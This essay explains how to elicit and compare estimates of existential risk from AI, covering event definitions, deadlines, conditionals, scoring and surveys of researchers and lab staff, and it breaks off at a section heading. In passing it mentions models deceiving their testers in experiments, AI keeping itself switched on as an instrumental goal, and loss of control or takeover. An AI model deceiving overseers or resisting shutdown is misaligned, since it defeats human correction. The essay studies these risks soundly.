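# Eliciting and reconciling estimates of existential risk from AI across safety and capabilities teams

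## What is being estimated and in what terms

An estimate of existential risk from AI is the probability a person gives to AI causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its own future. This probability is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". People who build AI systems and people who study their dangers often give very different estimates, sometimes within one company. If management asks two teams for the chance of an AI catastrophe and one answers 1% and the other 20%, the teams may disagree about the world, but they may also have answered different questions, and management can't tell which from the numbers alone.

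A capabilities team works to make AI systems more capable, for example in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. A safety team works to find or reduce the hazards of those systems. Many people do both kinds of work. An engineer who writes tests of how well a model can break into computers gives the safety staff evidence about a hazard and the training staff a score to raise. Because the labels are rough, it helps to record how each respondent spends their working time when comparing the two groups.

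To compare estimates of 1% and 20%, both teams need to be estimating the probability of the same event over the same period, with the same assumptions about what happens in the meantime. They also need to agree on whether their estimates should take other people's opinions into account.

### The event

Extinction is the narrowest candidate for the outcome to be estimated. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 forecasters. According to Hadshar's account, written with FRI, the tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left, and catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* argues that probably nothing in recorded history would meet the definition of catastrophe, since the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's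 people but took decades to do so. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus uses a threshold of 1% of the population, and thinks an incident of that size is much more likely than extinction, which would require killing people everywhere on earth.

In permanent disempowerment, humans survive, perhaps in comfort, but never again decide what happens to them. The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which covers both disempowerment and extinction. Mass death and disempowerment can happen together, but either can happen without the other. A plague could kill a billion people and leave the survivors in charge, and a takeover could kill nobody. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so a consistent person can't give it a higher probability than existential catastrophe as a whole. But they could consistently consider disempowerment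 either more or less likely than the death of 10% of humanity.

Estimates vary a good deal with the event being estimated. Hadshar reports that the AI experts in FRI's tournament gave a median of 12% for catastrophe from AI by 2100 and 3% for extinction. The superforecasters, people with top records in earlier and mostly short-run forecasting tournaments, gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The experts' median was four times as high for catastrophe as for extinction, and the superforecasters' was almost six times as high.

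In conversation, people often give a p(doom) without saying which event they mean. A reader's comment under King (2024), *Stop talking about p(doom)*, imagines Alice, who puts p(doom) at 90% and means disempowerment, and Bob, who puts it at 5% and means extinction. Both think disempowerment is very likely and neither is much worried that AI will kill everyone, so they agree about the future but believe they disagree. The reverse also happens, and *Taboo P(doom)* describes two people who give the same number although one fears that machines will take human bodies apart for their atoms and the other fears a slow loss of influence in which nobody dies.

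The term a speaker uses does not show which outcome they mean. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an online forum poll, about 80% of a self-selected group of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom, although the standard definition of existential catastrophe includes it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses "x-risk", short for existential risk, to mean only extinction by AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* sets 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, beside 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Hinton was speaking of extinction and Amodei of things going "really, really badly", so the figures do not show which of them is more worried.

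### The period and the conditions

King's list of things p(doom) can mean includes death by AI within five to ten years and death by AI within 80 to 200 years. The period can also change when someone repeats an estimate. During the public dispute over extinction odds in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at over 10% "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him correctly but then restates the claim as "by 2030", and the summary at the head of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives the period as "this decade".

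No general formula converts a person's estimate for one deadline into an estimate for another, so the person has to give a separate estimate for each date. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would imply about 4.4% by the end of 2030, since 1 − 0.9^0.43 ≈ 0.044, but hardly anyone thinks the risk is constant. The experts in FRI's tournament gave median estimates for extinction by AI of 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100, which puts less than a hundredth of the risk through 2100 in the first eight years of the forecast.

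Conditions need more care, because people often build them in without noticing. A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the supposition that another occurs. For events A and B it equals the probability that both occur divided by the probability of B:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Suppose the team that answered 20% assumed that someone will build AI able to do nearly all human work by 2040, while the team that answered 1% gave this a 25% chance. If the second team thinks such AI would have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, its overall estimate is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. The comparable figures are then 4% and 20%, since both assume that such AI is built by 2040. The teams still disagree about the danger, but by a factor of 5 rather than 20, and they also disagree about timing.

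After the tournament, FRI asked some of its forecasters a question of this kind. Hadshar reports that among the superforecasters who replied, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. AGI here means cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or something equally transformative. The original question specified AI as the cause of extinction but the follow-up did not, so the added condition may not account for the whole rise.

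An estimate also depends on whether the forecaster assumes that safety work will continue and succeed. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* argues for separating the overall chance of doom from the chance if people build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) soon and under present conditions. The distinction matters to a safety team because its own results are part of what it is predicting. For example, a researcher might expect a 30% chance of catastrophe if safety methods stay as they are, a 5% chance if they keep pace with AI systems, and a 60% chance that they keep pace. Her overall figure would be 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%. She could honestly answer 30%, 15% or 5%, depending on what she took the question to assume.

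### Whose view the number expresses

Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, distinguishes an independent impression from an all-things-considered belief. An independent impression is what you would believe if you set aside the mere fact that other people hold the views they do, though it may draw on their reasons. An all-things-considered belief also takes their disagreement into account. *Independent impression*, a reference page on the concept, traces the idea to a comment on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in which Rolf Nelson complained that there was no accepted term for it.

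Deference can make two teams appear to disagree when they read the evidence the same way. A safety researcher whose own reading of the arguments gives 40% may say 20% out of respect for sceptical colleagues, while a colleague with the same reading who makes no such allowance says 40%. Deference also makes a group look better informed than it is. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspects that most people who report a date for advanced AI have done little independent work on it, and that everything the field knows on the subject may stem from the same ten or so people. The same worry applies to estimates of risk. Asking each respondent for an estimate both before and after deferring to others takes one extra question.

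People still disagree about the risk when the terms are settled. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* surveyed 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic research world, asking how likely advanced AI is to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered between 60% and 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said nobody knows enough to make an estimate.

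### A probability for something that can happen only once

A p(doom) of 20% is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects the event given what that person knows. An insurer who puts the yearly chance of a house fire at 0.3% is reporting a frequency among many houses. P(doom) can't be a frequency of this kind because there is no set of past cases in which humanity faced this risk from AI, so no one can count how often it was destroyed.

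Betting is the traditional way to give such a number a meaning. Your degree of belief in an event is 20% if you would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 20 pence, a ticket that pays a pound if the event occurs. A ticket on extinction is worthless because nobody would be left to collect, so a comparison with a lottery works better. If an urn holds 100 balls, 20 of them red, and drawing a red ball seems exactly as likely to you as AI causing extinction by 2100, your probability is 20%. If drawing a red ball seems more likely, you can take out some red balls and compare again.

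Shendruk objects that the number has no data behind it and borrows an air of science. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that Hinton has called 10% "not unreasonable" while adding that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Axios adds that a figure of 10% inside a laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The objection is right as a warning against reading 10% as a measurement. But a degree of belief still has to be consistent with a person's other beliefs, so it can be partly checked today. Someone who gives 5% for extinction by 2050 and 3% for extinction by 2100 has made a mistake, whatever happens.

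### Odds, medians and means

Percentages are a poor scale for small probabilities. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Here are five invented answers from one office, expressed as percentages, odds and log-odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | −6.91 |
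| 1% | 0.0101 | −4.60 |
| 5% | 0.0526 | −2.94 |
| 20% | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| 80% | 4 | +1.39 |

Odds are useful because evidence multiplies them. An observation that is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a world that isn't triples the odds of catastrophe. Moving from 1% to 20% requires a likelihood ratio of about 25 (0.25 divided by 0.0101), while moving the same 19 percentage points from 40% to 59% requires only about 2.2. On the log-odds scale, evidence adds instead of multiplying, so the distance between two people's estimates shows how much evidence it would take to move from one to the other.

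The mean of the five answers is 21.2%, and the median, or middle answer, is 5%. Most of the gap comes from one respondent's answer of 80%, which contributes 16 of the mean's 21.2 points. If that person changed their answer to 40%, the mean would fall to 13.2% and the median would stay the same. Both figures are correct, and the mean is the probability you would expect to hold after adopting the belief of a respondent picked at random. FRI reports medians. "The average researcher thinks" could refer to either figure, and in a group like this one they differ by a factor of four.

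### Calibration and scoring

Forecasters in most fields earn trust by being right. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain, it rains about a fifth of the time. A scoring rule gives each forecast a number based on the outcome, and it is proper if forecasters expect to score best by stating what they believe.

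The best-known scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it does. A forecaster who believes the probability is 20% gets the best expected score by reporting 20%, which gives 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting 1% would raise the expected score to about 0.196, and reporting 50% would raise it to 0.25.

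Scoring forecasts against outcomes does not reward honest estimates of extinction risk. Under a squared-error score, where lower is better, a team that said 1% scores 0.0001 if the deadline passes safely, and a team that said 20% scores 0.04. If the catastrophe happens, they score 0.98 and 0.64, but nobody is alive to read the scores. Every score that anyone could read therefore favours the lower forecast, and a forecaster who cared only about those scores would answer zero whatever they believed. In Harford's summary, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions was to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford calls the waiting "not wholly satisfactory" here. Even a safe outcome would be little help in judging the forecasters, since one event cannot show whether a person's 20% was well calibrated.

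Distant deadlines are a separate problem, which also affects forecasts of disempowerment and mass death, even though those outcomes would leave witnesses. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the strongest believers in AI risk in FRI's tournament made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They consider this consistent with people seeking confirmation of their views when there is less risk of embarrassment. The pattern alone doesn't establish that explanation, because anyone who sincerely expects dangerous AI in the 2040s would also give low near-term figures and higher long-term ones.

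Researchers have devised ways to score forecasts that never resolve, but it is more direct to forecast events that do. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems estimate the chance that AI causes losses of various sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. The smaller losses are observable, so a forecaster can build a record on them. It is a matter of judgement how much a good record on billion-pound losses should raise trust in the same forecaster's estimate of extinction risk.

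## What surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists report

In several surveys, people who work on AI have estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe. Some surveys covered AI researchers in general, and others covered the much smaller community of safety specialists, who tend to give higher estimates. None was designed to sample the capabilities teams of the leading companies, so the results can't show what one company's staff believe. But two teams that disagree can compare their own estimates with the results, which also show how widely opinion varies within a single profession.

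### The AI Impacts series

The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time inviting people who had published at leading AI venues.

In 2016 Grace and her colleagues asked about the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Respondents divided 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 5% for the worst category. The medians for the other four, from best to worst, were 20%, 25%, 20% and 10%. The five medians can add up to 80% rather than 100% because each may come from a different respondent, so together they don't describe any one person's view.

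The 2016 round had 352 respondents. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the 2022 round had 738, and that the median estimate for an "extremely bad" outcome was again 5%. It also mentions that Zhang and colleagues got 2% from a similar but not identical question.

"Extremely bad" is a loose category, and extinction is only one example of it, so Grace's team also asked specifically about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". By 2023 there were three versions of this question, and each respondent got one at random. In the general version, respondents estimate how likely future AI advances are to cause this outcome. In the loss-of-control version, they estimate how likely human inability to control future advanced AI systems is to cause it. The third version adds "within the next 100 years" to the general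 question. These are the medians by round, from AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, with a dash where a round did not include the question.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect of HLMI | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version | – | 5% | 5% |
| Loss-of-control version | – | 10% | 10% |
| Version with a 100-year deadline | – | – | 5% |

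The question about catastrophe from losing control of AI is narrower than the one about catastrophe from AI advances in general, yet the people who were asked it gave a median twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But if a company gave one version to its safety team and the other to its capabilities team, the teams' medians could differ by a factor of two even if the teams agreed.

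Grace cautiously concludes from the table that the median researcher in the sample puts the general risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% or more, whichever version of the question people received. Anyone who gives 5% to a catastrophe within 100 years, or to one caused by loss of control, must, to be consistent, give at least 5% to an AI catastrophe at any time and from any cause.

### The round of December 2024

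AI Impacts collected the latest survey answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The project's summary page, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, gives the number of respondents but no estimates of risk, so the risk figures below come from a report by the Hungarian business site Portfolio. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six AI venues, and received 2,052 replies, or about 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses.

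The median answer to the general question was 10%, up from 5% the year before, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, which 1,489 people answered, the mean was 18.2%. Of those people, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The doubling of the median in fourteen months probably overstates how much opinion changed. People answer such questions in round numbers, so many say 5% or 10% and few say anything in between. The median therefore stays at 5% until half the respondents say 10% or more, and then it jumps. In the combined 2024 answers, 51% of respondents said 10% or more. If roughly 15 of the 1,489 had said 5% instead of 10%, the combined median would have been below 10%. In 2023, the share who said 10% or more was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The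 mean on the general question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Concern seems to have grown somewhat, though a change in who replied could explain part of a shift this size.

The most important limitation for comparing a company's teams is who was invited to take the survey. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks researchers at frontier AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. An engineer who trains large models but hasn't published a conference paper in years would not have been invited. The answers were also more than 18 months old when published, so they predate the AI systems that prompted the public argument over extinction odds in September 2026.

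### The spread inside the profession

Individual answers vary widely around the averages. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reexamined the 1,321 answers to the general question in the 2023 survey. Even the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Two researchers drawn at random from that survey could easily be further apart than the two teams with estimates of 1% and 20%, even if neither researcher belonged to a safety team.

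Such a wide range of answers is a reason to trust each one less. AI Impacts concedes that experts who disagree this much must each be fairly inaccurate on average, and that their answers often change with the framing of a question. In the 2024 round, two ways of asking when machines will be able to do all human work gave dates 56 years apart. Grace still thinks the answers are worth having. Even if every figure is a rough guess, the surveys show that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction, which people had often denied.

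Kauk asked 241 language models the general question in November 2026, and their estimates varied far less than the humans' had. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. But 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written, shaped by how companies train the models. If so, a company that adds a chatbot's estimate to its teams' own, hoping for a neutral view, is partly counting the surveys a second time.

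### People who did not reply

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%. In a comment under Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objects that many AI researchers don't seem much concerned about the risk, so they may not have opened the survey, and would have given lower answers if they had.

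It is possible to work out how much this could matter. Let s be the share of respondents who give at least 10%, and suppose that people who hold this view are r times as likely to reply as people who don't. The share among everyone invited is then

(s / r) / (s / r + 1 − s)

With the 2024 round's 51% and r = 2, the share is 0.255 / 0.745, or about 34%. So if worried researchers were twice as likely to reply, the true median would be below 10%, but about a third of the profession would still give at least 10%. To reduce that share to a tenth, r would have to be more than 9. At an overall response rate of 10%, that would require over half of the worried researchers to have replied, but fewer than 6% of the others. Non-response could easily have moved the median, but it can't plausibly account for the large minority who think the risk is serious.

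In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the 2023 round, Grace defends the survey mostly by arguing that r is close to 1. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and many of them had probably gone before the third page, where extinction first came up. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. The software randomly assigned respondents different versions of the extinction question, so only about a quarter answered the one with a deadline. Some critics wrongly took this to mean that most respondents had skipped the extinction questions.

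She also considers the worst case, in which the least concerned 5% dropped out and another 5% skipped the later extinction question. The medians would still be 5%, because so many people gave exactly that answer. The 2024 median of 10% is more sensitive to dropout. If 5% of participants had dropped out and all of them would have answered below 10%, counting them would lower the share at or above 10% from 51% to about 48%, putting the median below 10%.

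Safety researchers may also have been more likely to take the survey. Grace thinks they probably were, since a few wrote to check that interested colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so safety researchers were roughly a tenth of the sample at most. When she kept only the people who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median was still 5%. This is her best evidence, and it makes it very hard to believe that committed safety researchers produced the 5%. It doesn't show that respondents were typical, because among researchers who seldom think about the subject, those who were uneasy about AI may still have been more willing to spend 15 minutes on the survey.

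The known differences in response rates between groups are small or would make the survey understate concern. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely as average to reply, and their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was higher, so a sample with more of them would have been more pessimistic. In the 2024 round, Grace gave people who declined to take part a link where they could explain why. Only twelve out of many thousands used it, too few to show much, and two of them wanted to avoid consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as advocacy for slowing AI down. A better check, which Grace says her team could still do, would be to pay a random sample of non-respondents much more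 than the usual $50 and compare their answers with everyone else's.

### What the respondents had in mind

The surveys also leave it unclear which catastrophe people were estimating, which Grace considers one of the real weaknesses of her work. She broadened the question from extinction to any outcome that is effectively the end of humanity, so nobody can tell how much of a respondent's 10% is for everyone dying. That share may be small, since some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster and, in her experience, AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction. Reporting the median as a 10% "risk of extinction" therefore goes beyond what respondents said.

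Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different complaint from critics, who say that framing a survey this way promotes the idea of AI as an existential threat and who want more attention paid to discrimination, privacy and labour rights. AI Impacts points out that half the respondents answered questions about misinformation, inequality and other everyday risks before the survey mentioned extinction, even as an example. Respondents could also answer 0%, and at least one in twenty of those who got the general question did. But being asked the question may have nudged people who had no opinion towards 5%. There is no comparison group to test this, because everyone who finished the survey answered at least one question about extinction.

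### Groups of specialists

Safety specialists give higher figures than the field at large. In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, filled in a survey before the event. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The median answer to the general AI Impacts question was 10%, even though that question has no deadline, which should make its answers higher if anything.

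In odds, 10% is 1 to 9 and 25% is 1 to 3, so the typical safety leader and the typical published researcher differ by a factor of 3, about as much as one fairly strong piece of evidence could account for. The safety leaders differ much more among themselves, with answers between 5% and 95%. Those are odds between 1 to 19 and 19 to 1, a factor of 361.

Part of that range comes from the wording, since the respondents' comments show that they meant different things by "disempowerment". A respondent who counts permanent but benevolent rule by AI systems as disempowerment would give a higher figure than a colleague who expects the same future but doesn't count it.

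Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey is now mainly of historical interest because its 44 respondents answered before ChatGPT was released. All of them worked on long-term risks from AI. He asked how likely it was that the future would turn out drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and how likely it was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%. Neither question mentions extinction, and someone could assign high probabilities to both outcomes while still expecting humanity to survive and live reasonably well.

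Bensinger also recorded where his respondents worked and whether they did technical research or strategy. A company would want the same breakdown, but with 44 people spread over several organisations, one or two answers can move a group's median. The survey's conditions may also have affected the answers. A comment under *existential risk from ai survey results*, the post with the findings, suggests reasons why the figures were higher than some earlier estimates. People who publish an estimate under their own name may tend to have lower ones, and these respondents knew that the questions came from Bensinger. Some of the gap may also have been noise. Company staff are in a similar position when they know that the head of the safety team is asking or that their manager will see their names.

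In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups about human-level AI. Their results show that the division is not simply between people who fear AI and people who build it. These are the mean probabilities each group gave for an "extremely bad" long-run effect, which the survey described as an existential catastrophe.

| Group | Mean probability of "extremely bad" |
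|---|---|
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 24% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 18% |
| The most-cited AI authors | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 6% |

Attendees of the conferences on artificial general intelligence, many of whom hoped to build it, gave the highest figure. They also gave a higher probability of an "extremely good" effect than the most-cited authors did, 28% against 20%. People who took human-level AI seriously as a goal seem to have expected it to matter enormously, for better or worse. The groups were small, with 29 replies from the most-cited authors, and the figures are too old to represent opinion today. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a capabilities team will give the lower estimate.

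Severin Field's 2025 survey comes closest to comparing the kinds of people who work on safety and capabilities teams. Field grouped 111 AI experts into safety researchers, academics and people in industry, then asked how familiar they were with the main ideas of AI safety and how they reacted to arguments for and against worrying. The answers fell into two clusters, one from people who see AI as a controllable tool and the other from people who see it as an agent that humans may not be able to control. Most participants (78%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on.

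The participants who were least concerned were also the least familiar with the basic concepts, so Field suggests starting by explaining them. That is good advice if ignorance keeps concern low. But people who are already worried read more about the subject, so they would know the concepts even if learning them had never changed their minds.

### Knowledge or self-selection

The same ambiguity affects every comparison in which specialists give the higher figure. Safety researchers work with evidence that other people haven't seen, including failed safeguards and experiments in which models deceive their testers. If that evidence points to danger, their higher estimates reflect knowledge, and other people should raise theirs. But someone who already thinks the risk is 30% has a stronger reason to take up safety work than someone who thinks it is 1%, so safety researchers would give higher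 figures even if the work taught them nothing. Both explanations can apply to the same person, and researchers can't separate them with a survey that questions everyone only once.

In the AI Impacts data, which cover the profession at large, respondents who had given "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought to smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than those who had thought about them less. This is only weak evidence against the idea that anyone who looks hard at the subject will arrive at an estimate of 25%, because a person can think a great deal about it without seeing what safety researchers see.

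A survey that follows people over time would better separate the views they bring to a team from the views they form there. In an invented example, a company asks all its new researchers for an estimate in their first week, before they join a team, and again two years later. Those who join the safety team start at an average of 20% and finish at 26%, while those who join the capabilities team start at 8% and finish at 9%. The final gap is 17 percentage points, but 12 of those were present before anyone joined a team, so only the other 5 can come from what happened on the teams. The company would also need to survey people who leave, because if sceptics resign from the safety team, its average will rise even if nobody on it changes their mind.

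Those 5 points may not reflect knowledge either, because members of a team pick up each other's opinions as well as evidence. An experiment would help to separate the two. The company could pick capabilities researchers at random and have half of them spend a month studying the safety team's raw results and the best criticisms of those results, without learning the safety team's estimates. If their estimates rose towards the safety team's and the other half's did not, that would indicate that the evidence caused the change. A reverse experiment, in which safety researchers study what the capabilities team knows about how its systems behave in training, would test whether the safety team has missed something reassuring.

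Even that would only show what persuades people. To find out whether the persuaded group is better informed, the company would have to ask both groups for predictions it can check, such as whether the next model will get round a particular safeguard. Some training programmes for safety research have more good applicants than places. They could run a similar study at almost no cost by choosing among borderline candidates by lottery and later questioning both those admitted and those rejected.

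### Concern and probability

One widely reported result seems to contradict a median of 10%. In a survey published in 2025, O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns. Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The survey is larger than any round of the AI Impacts series, but AI Impacts puts its response rate at 4% and says that O'Donovan's team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

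The two results are compatible because a person's main concern need not reflect the probability they give to a catastrophe. A researcher might think there is a 10% chance that AI will end or disempower humanity at some point, and a 95% chance that it will flood the next election with convincing disinformation. She may well name disinformation as her main concern, because it is nearly certain and already under way. If everyone in the field answered as she does, the share naming existential risk would be 0% and the median estimate would be 10%.

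The 2024 AI Impacts round shows the same pattern within a single group of respondents. Portfolio reports that 83% of them felt substantial or extreme concern about AI making it easier to spread false information over the next thirty years. The figure was 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. So these respondents, whose median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was about 10%, were much more likely to worry about false information than about badly set goals. The 46% is far above 3% partly because they could mark as many concerns as they liked.

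When experts can pick only a few risks, their answers scatter, even if they can pick more than one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts each picked, from 24 kinds of AI risk, the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. If they had picked at random, about 12.5% would have picked each risk. In the study, 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 23.5% picked the centralisation of power, which came second. The ranking also differed from the one based on the experts' severity ratings. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth as a top concern but twentieth by severity.

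Newspapers sometimes turn the share of people who expect a bad outcome into a probability of that outcome. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 9.7% of them, or ten people, expected AI to have an extremely negative long-term effect on humanity. The poll would have given the same result whether the other 93 put the chance of such an effect at 1% or at 40%, so the 9.7% is not equivalent to a median estimate of about 10%.

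We also can't infer what people want done from their probability estimates. In the 2024 AI Impacts round, 34% of respondents said a faster global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 29% chose the current pace and 34% a slower one. Half the respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, so at least some of them must have preferred the current pace or a faster one.

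## What staff and companies have put on record

No AI company appears to have published a survey in which its safety and capabilities teams answered the same question about existential risk. The public evidence from inside the companies consists of personal statements, interviews, a few small staff surveys and the companies' own risk ratings. Most of the individuals chose to speak, so their statements show that a view exists inside a company but not how common it is.

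### A resignation and the replies to it

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his former employer, was acting responsibly. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his posts and several replies from people at the leading companies. Coxon had worked on pretraining at both firms, so the warning that started the autumn's public argument came from a capabilities researcher. Safety researchers backed him afterwards.

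Coxon's central claim is about what other people believe, and he gave no probability for their view or his own. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismisses the extinction scenario but accepts Coxon as a witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic commonly think. Coxon knew OpenAI much better than Anthropic. TechSpot dates his time at OpenAI from July 2023 to July 2026, which leaves about two months at Anthropic. Marcus warns that false claims about Coxon's time at Anthropic were circulating, but agrees that he spent most of the three years at OpenAI.

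International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes Coxon comparing OpenAI and Anthropic. He said many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand them well and describe the next year or two as "crunch time". He reported less concern at OpenAI, where he had spent longer. His account of Anthropic may still be accurate, but it is based on a short time at a company that talks about these risks a great deal.

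The period and the conditions also changed from one interview to the next. On X, he gave the end of the decade as the deadline. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction. Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'* reports that he told the BBC there is a "strong chance" that everyone could die soon if progress doesn't slow down. These statements are compatible, but nobody could combine them into one probability without asking him.

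Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours with the estimate already mentioned, an over 10% chance that all humans die within the next decade. He added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In a follow-up reported by International Business Times in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he called the extinction risk from present chatbots low. He worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

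Hubinger's statement is the most useful of the September ones because a named person gave his own probability for a stated event and period. But "over 10%" is only a lower bound. Someone who believes the probability is 11% (odds of about 1 to 8) could say it, and so could someone who believes it is 60% (3 to 2), so a company that wanted to average his view with other people's would have to ask him for an actual figure.

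Other staff agreed without giving numbers. Anna Wang, who worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, called Coxon's view common among her peers, and Alex Turner, who left DeepMind in June, said many researchers share it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he doesn't know his probability of literal extinction, though he finds the pace of development terrifying and sees several ways for things to go badly. A person can be very worried and have no estimate, and if a form requires a number, they may make one up on the spot.

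Axios reported that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board and its safety committee in the same week. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano also wrote that he expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. This second statement gives a high conditional probability but not how likely he thinks the condition is, so his overall estimate remains unknown.

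Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, says in LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) that, in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are. If he is right, an average over all staff understates the concern of the people who make the decisions. But Marks works on safety, and the senior people he knows best may do so too, so their concern may reflect their type of work rather than their seniority. A company could test this with a survey that records both.

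In July, a larger group of more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories had already signed a letter that Fortune (2026) treats as a sign of growing concern. That many signatures show that more than a handful of employees are uneasy. But the letter can't replace a survey, because signatories agreed with a text without giving a probability, and those who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen it.

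### Staff who are unconvinced

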